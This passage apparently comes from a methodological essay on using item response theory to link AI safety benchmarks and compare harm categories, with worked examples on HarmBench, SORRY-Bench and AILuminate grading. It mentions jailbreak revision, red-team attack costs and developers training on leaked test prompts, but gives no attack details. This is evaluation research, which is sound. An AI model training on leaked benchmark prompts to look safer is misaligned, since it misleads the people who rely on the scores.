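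Differences in the model pools could also contribute. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models made by five companies, and most are near copies of one another, since changing a model's randomness moved its estimated ability by only 0.04 logits on average. Some of xAI's models gave harmful responses far more often than the rest, and a large general difference like this strengthens the first dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 134 models from many more developers, so smaller differences in safety profile had more chance to appear.

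Zhang and colleagues' data may also be less noisy because they collected ten responses per prompt. When they simulated responses governed by a single dimension, that dimension accounted for 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. The other studies used one response per prompt, as did the XSafety analysis, which had a lower ratio.

But those percentages make noise look like a stronger explanation than it is. Noise can hide a dominant dimension, but it shouldn't create a second one that keeps improving predictions for hidden responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also set the models' randomness to zero, and their factor analysis used abilities estimated from hundreds of prompts, so much of the noise had already averaged out. Recalculating MultiJail's ratio with only one of the ten responses would show how much the repetition matters, and the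 data are public.

Models most likely share a strong general tendency to refuse blunt harmful requests, with smaller differences by form and topic that are clearer in some datasets and tests than in others. Even on MultiJail, the rankings of harm categories by difficulty were only moderately similar across models (a concordance of 0.465, where 1 means identical rankings). Some of the variation could be due to chance, because most categories had few harmful responses.

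### Why harm categories have no translations

Researchers have reason to expect a prompt and its translation to be equally difficult before they look at any responses. They can ask a bilingual speaker whether the two make the same request, then check whether models respond to both in the same way.

Translation often changes a question's difficulty, even in subjects less sensitive than safety. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in eleven languages. The correlation between a problem's difficulty in two languages averaged about 0.50, and ranged from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Discrimination was much less consistent than difficulty. Translation may also change the difficulty of a request whose danger depends on slang, local law or tone, so a translated prompt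 is only a candidate anchor until someone has checked it.

Harm categories have no candidate anchor prompts. A researcher can translate an English prompt into Swahili without changing the request, but has to change the request to turn a self-harm prompt into a cybercrime prompt. Even if the grammar, length and tone stay the same, the difficulty may change.

Some MultiJail prompts have two labels, such as weapons and violence. Each is still one request with one set of responses, though it might look like a shared prompt. There are no separate weapons and violence versions to compare, so the responses can't show whether the prompt is equally difficult as an example of each category.

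In the study, models responded safely to 97.8% of the prompts asking for personal information and 86.5% of those about child abuse. The formula has a term for each model's shift in each language but none for its shift in each category, so it attributes that difference to prompt difficulty. Adding such a term would be easy, but without an anchor one couldn't tell from the responses how much of the difference to assign to it, and a translated prompt can't serve as an anchor between categories.

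## Linking two safety benchmarks through shared prompts or shared models

Unlike two harm categories, two benchmarks can share prompts, and a shared prompt can serve as an anchor between them if it is equally hard in both. Such a link is useful when a benchmark has become too easy and needs a replacement, because developers have withdrawn many of the models tested on the old benchmark and nobody can run them on the new one.

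Exam boards routinely have to compare scores from tests that differ in difficulty. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) gives the example of the SAT, a US university admissions test, which had a new form at every national test date so that no candidate would know the questions in advance. The forms were never exactly equally difficult, so the scores had to be adjusted. Linking is any method of putting scores from two tests on a related scale. Equating is the strictest kind and makes scores from two forms interchangeable for any purpose. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the practice to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for First World War recruits. Its makers assigned questions to forms at random, which discouraged cheating and made the forms about equally difficult.

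### Who takes which test

Cook and Eignor describe three designs for collecting the data, and each has a counterpart for language models.

| Design | Exams | Safety benchmarks | What the link assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | The same candidates take both forms | The same models answer both benchmarks | Each model has the same ability on both |
| Random groups | Two random groups take one form each | A pool of models splits at random | The two halves are equally able on average |
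| Anchor test | Different groups take forms with some questions in common | Different models answer benchmarks with some prompts in common | The shared prompts are equally hard in both |

Exam boards rarely use the single-group design, because few candidates would sit two long exams. It is the natural choice for AI researchers, because a model doesn't get tired and can't learn from the first benchmark if each prompt starts a new conversation. HELM Safety already runs the same models on several benchmarks.

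Random groups work badly with so few test-takers. If two random groups have 2,500 candidates each, the standard error of the difference between their average abilities is about 0.03 standard deviations. With 40 models in each group it is 0.22, which could easily hide a real difference in difficulty or create a false one.

Only the anchor design, which links benchmarks through shared prompts, can use old results from withdrawn models. Cook and Eignor's rule of thumb is that the shared questions should make up at least 20% of the test and resemble the rest in content and difficulty. SORRY-Bench, with 440 prompts, would need at least 88 shared prompts. Some benchmarks already overlap by accident. When de Sá and colleagues merged three datasets, 20 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests duplicated requests in AdvBench or HarmBench. That just meets the 20% minimum for JailbreakBench, but AdvBench would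 need 104 shared requests.

An analyst who has all the responses can fit both benchmarks together, which puts every prompt and model on one scale. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial, also describes fitting the new test form while holding the shared questions at their old values. The remaining option is to fit each benchmark separately and convert one scale to the other.

### Why separate scales differ by a stretch and a shift

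Most programs take a scale's zero and unit from the average and standard deviation of the cohort's abilities, so two benchmarks taken by different models get different scales. Let T be a model's ability on some common scale, m₁ and s₁ the mean and standard deviation of the old benchmark's cohort on that scale, and m₂ and s₂ those of the new benchmark's cohort. The model's ability on each fitted scale is

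θ_old = (T − m₁) / s₁

θ_new = (T − m₂) / s₂

Solving the second equation for T and substituting it into the first gives

θ_old = (s₂ / s₁) × θ_new + (m₂ − m₁) / s₁

This is a straight line, θ_old = A × θ_new + B, in which A is the stretch and B the shift. Prompt difficulties follow the same line because they are on the same scale as ability. Nobody knows the cohorts' means and standard deviations on a common scale, but each anchor prompt has a difficulty estimate from both fits. If b_old = A × b_new + B for every anchor, then

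SD(b_old) = A × SD(b_new)

mean(b_old) = A × mean(b_new) + B

The shift drops out of the first equation because adding a constant doesn't change a standard deviation. Rearranging gives the mean–sigma transformation:

A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A × mean(b_new)

Suppose three shared prompts have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the new benchmark and −0.5, 1 and 2.5 on the old one. The means are 0 and 1, and the old difficulties are 1.5 times as spread out, so A is 1.5 and B is 1. A model with an ability of 0.4 on the new benchmark has an ability of 1.5 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.6 on the old scale. The analyst converts difficulties in the same way and divides discriminations by 1.5. If the analyst scaled ability to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both fits, the new cohort is safer on average by one standard deviation of the old cohort, and its abilities are 1.5 times as spread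 out.

Rasch's model gives every prompt the same discrimination, which fixes the unit, so the scales from two separate fits differ only by a shift. In Cook and Eignor's example, 20 shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.76 in one fit and 0.43 in the other, so the analyst adds 0.33 to every estimate in the second.

Real anchors never fall exactly on a line, and errors in their estimated difficulties can bias mean–sigma linking by inflating the observed spread. Suppose the anchors' true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on both scales. If the estimates have a standard error of 0.6 on the old benchmark, because few models took it, and 0.3 on the new one, the observed standard deviations will be about 1.17 and 1.04. The estimate of A will then be about 1.12 instead of 1, and the conversion will exaggerate differences between models by 12%.

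### Matching response curves with the Stocking–Lord method

The statisticians Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord proposed a method in 1983 that compares the anchors' whole response curves. For any ability, the fitted model predicts how many of the anchor prompts an AI model will answer safely. An analyst can make this prediction from the old estimates, and again from the new estimates after converting them with trial values of A and B. The program looks for the A and B that minimize

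Σ w(θ) × [Σ P_old,j(θ) − Σ P_new,j(θ)]²

The outer sum runs over a range of abilities, and the weights w(θ) can emphasize abilities that many models have. The inner sums run over the anchor prompts, where P_old,j and P_new,j are the two predicted probabilities of a safe response to prompt j.

Analysts often prefer Stocking–Lord because it uses discrimination as well as difficulty and gives little weight to errors that hardly affect the predictions. The example could include a fourth anchor that nearly every model refuses, with a new difficulty of −4. Its old difficulty should be −5, but if the old fit puts it at −7, mean–sigma gives a stretch of 1.94 and a shift of 0.94. A model with a new ability of 2 then converts to 4.8 instead of 4.0. Yet with a discrimination of 1, the difference between −5 and −7 changes the chance of a safe response by less than two percentage points for any model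 with an old-scale ability of −1 or more. The Stocking–Lord conversion would therefore barely change. This matters for safety benchmarks because they contain many prompts that almost every model refuses.

Stocking–Lord can't correct for a bad set of anchors. The studies that found it better than rival methods used anchors whose difficulty hadn't changed. If several anchors have become easier for the newer models, the curves will match well at the wrong values of A and B.

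### Whether HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could be equated

Software can fit a linear conversion (a stretch and a shift) between the scales of almost any two tests, even if they measure unrelated things. Testing specialists therefore call a link an equating only if it meets five conditions. The tests must measure the same construct (the underlying quantity) with equal reliability, and the conversion must be symmetric, fair to every test-taker and the same for every population.

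HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are a relatively promising pair to link, since models' abilities on them correlated at 0.89. That correlation apparently excludes HarmBench's copyright prompts, and including them would make the two benchmarks less likely to measure the same construct. Other pairs would more clearly measure different constructs. For example, Ai2 found that the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, another safety dataset, were more closely associated with safety and its harmless prompts with general reasoning, so a single WildJailbreak score mixes the two.

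The two benchmarks could be similarly reliable overall, but not by category. HarmBench has 67 usable cybercrime prompts, while each SORRY-Bench category has ten. Converting the category scores can give them the same average and spread, but it doesn't make the ten-prompt score more precise.

Symmetry requires that converting a score to the other scale and back gives the original score. Mean–sigma linking is symmetric, but prediction by regression is not. With a correlation of 0.89, a model one standard deviation above average on SORRY-Bench is predicted to be 0.89 standard deviations above average on HarmBench, and predicting back from there gives 0.79. For this reason, Moses treats prediction as a separate kind of linking. Prediction can be the right tool for making the best guess at a missing HarmBench score.

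Under Lord's fairness condition, called equity, two tests are equated only if it makes no difference to any test-taker which one they take. HarmBench includes contextual requests, whereas SORRY-Bench's original prompts are all commands, so the developer of a model that handles commands well and contextual requests badly would much rather report a converted SORRY-Bench score. Taken literally, Lord's condition rules out equating raw scores on any two tests that differ in difficulty. Exam boards equate such tests anyway, but the versions they equate differ only slightly. Cook and Eignor warn that no equating procedure will work well for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability.

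Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, give ways to measure failures of the last condition. An analyst calculates the conversion for all models and again for each group, such as open-weight and closed models, and summarizes the differences at a given score x as

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g × [L_g(x) − L(x)]²) / SD_old

L is the conversion for all models, L_g is the conversion for group g, and w_g is the group's share of the models. If the old scale has a standard deviation of 1 and an ability of 0.4 converts to 1.6 for all models, 1.4 for one half and 1.8 for the other, the result is 0.2. The value for the two safety benchmarks is still unknown, but the responses that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released would allow a first estimate.

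The two benchmarks could therefore be roughly linked but not equated. Equating would be more likely to work for two editions of one benchmark. A team could write a large pool of prompts to one specification, divide it at random like the Army Alpha's questions, score both halves with the same judge, and hold one half in reserve until the other is no longer useful.

### How researchers have joined capability benchmarks

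Researchers have done much more linking of capability benchmarks than of safety benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It uses each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions were often unavailable. The paper applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of questions, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope (the equivalent of discrimination).

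Shared models can link benchmarks of very different difficulty. WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, can't separate the best recent models, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, can't separate the early ones. The two are connected through models in between, which have been tested on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. To strengthen the connections, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, was 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with rescaled numbers, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

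The scale assumes a single capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. Ho and colleagues also think the scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. Saturated safety benchmarks have the opposite problem, because most models score near the top.

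The number of benchmarks on a topic also affects the result, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested a remedy in which benchmarks with similar descriptions share their weight, using 148 benchmarks with developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations. They listed some benchmarks several times and measured how far the models moved in the ranking. Models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with shared weights. A joined safety scale would need a similar correction, because safety benchmarks often borrow prompts from one another.

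Shared models can also link individual questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that shortens benchmarks by choosing suitable questions for each model. For ATLAS, the researchers calibrated questions from five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. Fitting each benchmark in one run would have taken too much computation, so they divided its questions into subsets, fitted each subset separately and joined the results with mean–sigma. Every model had answered every question, so thousands of shared models linked the subsets.

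Nobody appears to have published a conversion between two safety benchmarks. The closest work is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who tested largely the same models on eight safety benchmarks but estimated abilities on a separate scale for each. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, put AIR-Bench on a joint scale with exam questions and other capability tests. They fitted Rasch's model to responses from 172 models on 22 datasets, giving each model a single ability. The average AUC on held-out responses was 0.83, compared with 0.87 when each model had a separate ability for each dataset. The single ability predicts responses well but isn't a measure of safety, because a scale dominated by capability questions mostly ranks models by capability.

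HELM Safety's results allow a crude link between SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. In Stewart and colleagues' analysis, the average pass rate was about 0.93 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.67 on HarmBench. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1 and measured the same ability, SimpleSafetyTests would be about 1.9 logits easier than HarmBench. HarmBench's copyright prompts make it doubtful that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

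### How leaked anchors and new judges distort a link

An anchor that links two benchmarks has to stay the same while everything else changes. Safety prompts make poor anchors because developers can train on any that become public. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how seeing test questions in training can inflate a model's score. *Design*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes such accidental exposure from deliberate manipulation, which adapts to the test. A developer who knew which prompts were anchors would gain most by training on those.

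In Rasch's model, the conversion is a shift equal to the anchors' average old difficulty minus their average new difficulty. If training on leaked anchors has made them one logit easier for the newer models, the shift is one logit too large and every newer model looks one logit safer than it is. A model with a true attack success rate of 27% on typical prompts would appear to have a rate of 12%. If only a quarter of the anchors leaked, the error would be a quarter of a logit. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, stress that an error in the conversion can affect every candidate's score. For the same reason, a leak that helps many models will also make new models that never saw the leaked prompts look safer than they are.

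If only a few anchors leak, they should stand out because they will fall away from the line that the others follow. If all the anchors leaked and became easier by the same amount, they would still fall on a line, and the result would look like a general improvement in safety. The study of ten languages had the same problem when half of its simulated prompts changed in the same direction. Keeping the anchors secret would protect against this, but the owners of both benchmarks would have to cooperate, and prompts that are already public can't be made secret again.

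A new judge can shift the scale even if the models and prompts stay the same. For example, two judges might both catch 90% of harmful responses, but the old one wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and the new one wrongly flags 6%. A model with a true attack success rate of 5% would then appear about half a logit less safe under the new judge.

This problem has occurred with capability benchmarks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) linked two leaderboards through the models that appear on both. Both leaderboards use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but one records the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, and the other records only whether its answer was correct. Abilities differed systematically between the two testing procedures, although the questions came from the same benchmark.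 As a precaution, Lin and Lin repeated one of their analyses without 38 benchmarks whose scores came from conflicting procedures.

For a safety benchmark, the best fix is to keep the old responses and rescore them with the new judge. This works even for withdrawn models, provided their responses were saved. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing results question by question. Linking through shared prompts also requires these results, because average scores are not enough to estimate the difficulty of an anchor prompt.

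### Related models and changes over time

Software usually calculates the uncertainty of a link as though every model were an independent test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu note that related models can violate this assumption, and that asking one model the same question many times doesn't create more test-takers. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a sense of the scale. If 120 models come from 20 families of six, and the errors of models within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth

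120 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 34

independent models. The standard errors would then be almost twice as large as the software reports. An analyst can get a more honest figure by repeatedly resampling whole families instead of single models. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution with ATLAS by testing it on model families that they had left out of the calibration, and they report that the question estimates carried over reasonably well.

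As models improve, anchors become less useful even if they never leak, because prompts that models almost always answer safely add little information. An anchor loses about 90% of its information when models go from one logit above its difficulty to four. A long-running benchmark would therefore have to replace its anchors in stages, linking each edition to the one before. If the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.1 logits at each step and the errors are independent, the total standard error after nine steps is 0.3 logits. A bias of 0.1 logits that repeats at every step adds up faster, reaching 0.9 logits after nine steps.

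Truong and colleagues estimated the ability of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, an example of the tracking that a stable scale allows.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Release | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 |

OpenAI released version 0125 in January 2024, but the paper dates it to January 2023 and concludes that safety improved until June and then declined. With the correct date, the estimates fell twice in a row after June 2023. The later versions may simply have helped more often with the professional advice and automated decisions that models are supposed to refuse in AIR-Bench, so the fall may not mean that GPT-3.5 became more dangerous.

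### Predicting difficulty from a prompt's text

Two benchmarks might not need shared prompts or shared models if a prompt's wording were enough to predict its difficulty. Truong and colleagues tested this on the 217,268 questions in their 22 datasets. They used Meta's Llama-3-8B to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content, then converted the list into a difficulty with a linear formula. They chose the formula's weights to make the observed responses as probable as possible under Rasch's model. The predicted difficulties fitted the responses about as well as conventional estimates did, on both training and test data. Results were similar when they used a different language model to represent the text.

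The predicted difficulties can replace calibration when someone adds questions to an existing benchmark, but linking two benchmarks is more demanding. Truong and colleagues put a short description of the dataset before every question, so a formula fitted to all 22 datasets could learn that questions with a certain description tend to be hard. That helps predict the difficulty of another AIR-Bench question, but not the average difficulty of a benchmark on which no model has been tested, which a link has to supply. The formula is also fitted to past responses, so it can rate the prompts on a topic as hard when those models were just weak on that topic.

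The team also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. It produced 64 candidates at a time and kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. The average gap was 0.15 logits on test data, but this doesn't show how hard the questions really were. In a better test, 35 models answered two sets of 1,000 generated AIR-Bench questions. For the eight models that the team had left out of the calibration, abilities on the generated and original questions had a correlation of about 0.81. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.96.

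Generated questions could still ease the problem of leaks, because a team could replace its prompts before developers had time to train on them. Each new set would need some real model responses to check the predicted difficulties. Predicting difficulty from a prompt's text might also help catch leaked anchors. Training on a prompt changes how models respond to it but not its wording, so an anchor that has become much easier than its text suggests would be worth investigating.

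## Putting harm categories on one scale

Every model that takes a safety benchmark answers the prompts in all of its harm categories, so any two categories share test-takers. But linking two tests through shared test-takers assumes that each test-taker is equally able on both, and a comparison of harm categories is supposed to find out whether that is true. Without the assumption, the responses leave one number in each category undetermined.

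### Why responses alone can't settle the question

Within one category, Rasch's formula makes the log-odds of a safe response equal to ability minus difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Adding a constant k to every model's ability in the category, and to the difficulty of every prompt in it, gives

(θ + k) − (b + k) = θ − b

Every predicted probability stays the same. The responses are therefore as compatible with hard prompts and safe models as with easy prompts and weak models. Testing more models or writing more prompts doesn't help, because the same constant applies to them too.

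The constants matter when an analyst compares categories. A model's gap between categories A and B is G = θ_A − θ_B, but adding the constants k_A and k_B changes it to G + k_A − k_B, which can be any size and have either sign. Most software sets the average ability in each category to zero, which amounts to assuming that models are, on average, equally safe in every category.

Comparing the gaps of two models removes the constants:

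(G₁ + k_A − k_B) − (G₂ + k_A − k_B) = G₁ − G₂

The responses can therefore show that one model's gap between two categories is unusual compared with other models'. In Chu and colleagues' jailbreak study, for example, the gap between terrorist content and political activities was about 2.7 logits wider for GPT-4 than for Vicuna. This difference doesn't depend on how hard the two sets of questions were.

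### One model against a reference group

Suppose a group of reference models and a new model answer the same prompts, with these rates of harmful responses:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 2% | 10% |
| New model | 3% | 12% |
| Difference, percentage points | 1 | 2 |
| Difference, logits | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The logit differences are ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.02/0.98) = 0.42 for A and ln(0.12/0.88) − ln(0.10/0.90) = 0.20 for B. The new model fails more often in B, but on the logit scale it falls further behind the reference models in A. The raw rates are more useful to someone who wants to know how often the model fails on these prompts, while a developer looking for something that other developers handle better should start with A.

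A sample of 1,000 prompts per category is too small to confirm the reversal. Even with the reference rates known exactly, the difference between 0.42 and 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6 logits. Ruling out zero would take about 3,800 prompts per category.

Category averages can also mislead because they don't show which prompts the models failed. Suppose the reference models' harmful responses in B all come from a fifth of the prompts, on which they fail half the time. The new model's 12% could then come from failing 60% of the time on those same prompts, which is 0.41 logits worse than the reference. The difference between A and B would almost disappear. Fitting an item response model to the individual responses avoids this problem.

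Finally, the constants cancel only if a logit means the same in both categories. The two-parameter model doesn't guarantee this, because an analyst can stretch each category's scale as well as shift it. To correct for this, the analyst can divide each difference by the standard deviation of abilities among models in that category. If the standard deviation is 0.8 logits in A and 0.3 in B, the new model is 0.5 standard deviations below the reference in A and 0.7 in B, so B is the worse category again.

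### How AILuminate grades each hazard

MLCommons uses a reference group in AILuminate, its family of safety benchmarks. The main benchmark tests chatbots in twelve harm categories, which it calls hazards, with 1,000 secret prompts in each. In June 2026, MLCommons listed version 1.0 as the current release. (Its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, uses 1.1 for the suite that includes French.) A system gets one overall grade and one for each hazard, based on its share of violating responses.

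| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference combines the two best-scoring models that have open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. For each hazard, the reference rate is the higher of the two models' rates. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems but doesn't name the two reference models. Google's Gemma 2 9b is probably one of them, since it is the only model of eligible size graded Very Good. The other may be Llama 3.1 8b or Phi 3.5 Mini, both graded Good.

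Readers can work out the reference rates from individual reports such as MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, which gives the cut-offs for every hazard. The reference rate is the cut-off for Poor divided by three.

| Hazard | Reference rate | Highest rate graded Good |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 36.6% |
| Sexual content | 24.1% | 36.2% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 33.8% |
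| Violent crimes | 21.7% | 32.6% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Specialized advice | 18.5% | 27.8% |
| Intellectual property | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Defamation | 17.9% | 26.9% |
| Privacy | 17.1% | 25.7% |
| Sex-related crimes | 15.5% | 23.3% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.9% | 22.4% |
| Hate | 11.1% | 16.7% |

A system that gives violating responses to 20% of the prompts in both weapons and hate gets a Good for weapons and a Fair for hate. It could give violating responses to more than a third of the weapons prompts and still get a Good for weapons. This is reasonable if the weapons prompts are harder. But if the two small reference models are just bad at refusing weapons requests, the grades hide a weakness that many systems may share.

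The grades do allow comparisons between systems within a hazard. They also show how a system compares with the reference in each hazard. A system graded Fair for hate and Good for weapons does worse relative to the reference on hate than on weapons, but it isn't necessarily less safe on hate in absolute terms. In its FAQ, MLCommons presents the hazard grades as insights into a system's strengths and weaknesses, which is true only in this relative sense. It also states there that hazards are "evaluated relative to other categories", but the grading formula compares each hazard only with the reference rate for that hazard.

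The Excellent grade is the exception, because its cut-off is 0.1% in every hazard. With 1,000 prompts, that equals one violating response. No system received an overall Excellent in the published results. The fixed cut-off is useful as a safety target, but it is easier to meet in a hazard with easier prompts.

Even as relative measures, the hazard grades are not strictly comparable. A grade of Poor requires three times the reference rate, which is 1.4 logits worse than the reference for hate but 2.1 for weapons. The reference can also come from a different model for each hazard, so the reference rates taken together may not match those of any real system.

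The judge adds another distortion. MLCommons designed it to miss as few violating responses as possible, which means it wrongly flags more safe ones. MLCommons argues that the reference models' scores have the same bias, which reduces its effect on grades. But false positives push ratios towards 1. Suppose the judge catches every violating response in a hazard and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and the reference has a true rate of 5%. Its measured rate is then 14.5%. A system that never gives a violating response has a measured rate of 10%, which is 0.69 times the reference, so it gets only a Good. A system with a true rate of 20%, four times the reference, gets a Fair instead of a Poor. If the judge wrongly flags fewer responses in another hazard, the same true rates could produce different grades there.

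MLCommons' draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* instead uses a single set of cut-offs to grade each system on plain and jailbroken prompts, with an implied reference rate of 15.4%. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack. If each set of prompts had had its own reference rate, as each hazard does, a system that lost as much safety as the reference models would have kept roughly the same grade, and the attack's effect would have largely disappeared from the results.

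### Scaling different subjects to one population

Exam boards face the same problem when they report scores in different subjects. A vocabulary test and a mathematics test measure different things, so exam boards can't equate them, but they can scale both to the same population. In 1995 the College Board reset the SAT's verbal and mathematics scales so that students who graduated in 1990 would average about 500 on each. On the old scales, those averages had drifted about 50 points apart, and a student who scored 450 on both was above average in verbal skills and below average in mathematics. On the new scales, equal scores mean roughly equal standing in that population, not equal knowledge of vocabulary and mathematics, which has no obvious meaning.

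AILuminate's hazard grades work in a similar way, but with a reference population of two models instead of about a million students. Two models can easily both be unusually strong in one category relative to another. If abilities have a standard deviation of one logit in each category and a correlation of 0.75 between categories, as is typical of HarmBench, the gap between a model's abilities in two categories has a standard deviation of about 0.7 logits across models. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.5 logits for two randomly chosen models, compared with 0.07 for 100.

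A larger reference group is feasible, since MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the AILuminate family has already benchmarked 109 models. Using only the best small open models suits setting a standard that developers can meet, but a broad group would be better for finding unusual profiles. The group would also have to stay fixed, or a system's grades could change when the group does. Gemma 2 9b is graded Very Good in English but only Good in the French version of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The grades don't show how much of that difference comes from Gemma and how much from the French reference.

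No reference population, however large, can reveal a weakness that all its members share. Finding one requires information from outside the responses.

### Prompts from real traffic

Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison between categories in only one case, where a company samples harmful requests from its own users. The sample doesn't determine the missing constant, but the company can find out which requests the model fulfils most often without it.

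The sample has to represent the harmful requests that people send, including the disguised ones, which are the hardest to find. Suppose the model fulfils 5% of blunt requests and 40% of disguised ones, and that half the requests in category A are disguised but only a tenth of those in category B. The true rates are 22.5% and 8.5%. If the company draws its sample with a filter that finds 90% of the blunt requests and 30% of the disguised ones, the measured rates are 13.8% and 6.3%, and the gap between the categories shrinks from 14 points to 7.5.

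Users also adapt to the model. They may stop asking about topics it always refuses, or rephrase a request until it works, so the results go out of date. The company also has to decide whether to count five versions of the same request as one goal or five.

The major red-teaming datasets don't use this method. AILuminate's prompts are artificial too, partly to protect users' privacy. Developers have the necessary logs and could publish rates by category without releasing the requests.

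### Expert judgment

Expert ratings of how hard each prompt should be to answer safely could determine the constants if the same rating meant the same difficulty in every category. This is hard to check because a specialist in biological weapons and a specialist in self-harm may disagree about what counts as a well-disguised request. Severity ratings are a poor substitute because the most severe prompts are often the easiest to answer safely. Zhou and colleagues' demand scales don't cover harm categories.

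Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that red teams set targets for the distribution of difficulty within each category. This helps separate models of different ability, but it doesn't make categories comparable if the difficulties come from models' responses. Suppose a team calibrates each category separately, setting the models' average ability to zero in each, and then picks prompts with the same distribution of difficulties in every category. The average model will fail about equally often in every category because the team chose the prompts that way, so any weakness that the models share in one category won't appear in the results.

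Experts may be more useful for setting standards than for estimating difficulty. In the Angoff method, a common way to set exam pass marks, experts estimate how often a barely passing candidate would answer each question correctly. For a safety benchmark, they could decide how often a barely acceptable model may respond harmfully to each prompt. If the resulting limits were 1% for weapons and 10% for professional advice, a model that responded harmfully to 2% of weapons prompts and 8% of advice prompts would fail on weapons and pass on advice, even though its rate on advice is higher. These limits would show where a model falls short of what people require. They depend on value judgments, so the experts would have to publish their reasons and disagreements. No major safety benchmark appears to set limits for each category in this way.

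### Attackers' time and money

An attacker's effort is an attractive common scale because an hour or a dollar is the same in every harm category. Comparing effort would show which categories of harmful help take the least effort to obtain. The comparison also depends less on the benchmark's wording, because attackers can keep rewriting a request until they find a version that works. In an early pilot for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic revision, so a fixed set of prompts can be a poor guide to how well a model resists a determined attacker.

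The safety research organisation FAR.AI has used this approach to compare models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The test measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the leaderboard ranks the models' safeguards. Comparing harm categories would require a separate cost for each kind of attack and a way to make the goals comparable.

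The effort needed to get a harmful answer from a model is hard to compare across harm categories. Getting a phishing email may take less effort than getting a full plan for making a toxin, because the plan is longer and requires more knowledge. A model that can't produce the plan will also look hard to attack, even if it is willing to try. For a fair comparison, the attackers need similar expertise in each field, since a chemist can tell quickly whether an answer about chemistry is useful but may spend hours checking computer code.

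Some attacks will not have succeeded when the money or time runs out. If attackers reach eight of ten cybercrime goals within ten hours but only three of ten biological ones, the median time for the biological goals is more than ten hours, but its exact value is unknown. Leaving out the failures would make the biological category look much easier to attack than it is. Survival analysis can account for these unfinished attacks, as it does for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

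### The same requests for every harm

Benchmark builders could also give every harm category the same mix of requests. For example, six harms, four forms of request (a question, a command, a fictional scene and a request with background material) and three levels of detail make 72 combinations. Ten prompts per combination would give 720 prompts, or 120 per harm. This would avoid the problem with HarmBench, where every copyright prompt has a form that no other category uses.

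An analyst could then split each prompt's difficulty into four parts:

b = topic + form + detail + remainder

Crossing the prompts, so that every harm appears with the same forms and levels of detail, keeps form and detail from contributing to a gap between harms, provided that they have the same effect in each. The topic term still can't be separated from models' average ability on that topic, because adding the same constant to both leaves the predicted results unchanged. Crossing doesn't determine this constant, but it makes the constant matter less, because when requests differ only in the harm, "the topic is harder" and "models are weaker on the topic" mean nearly the same thing.

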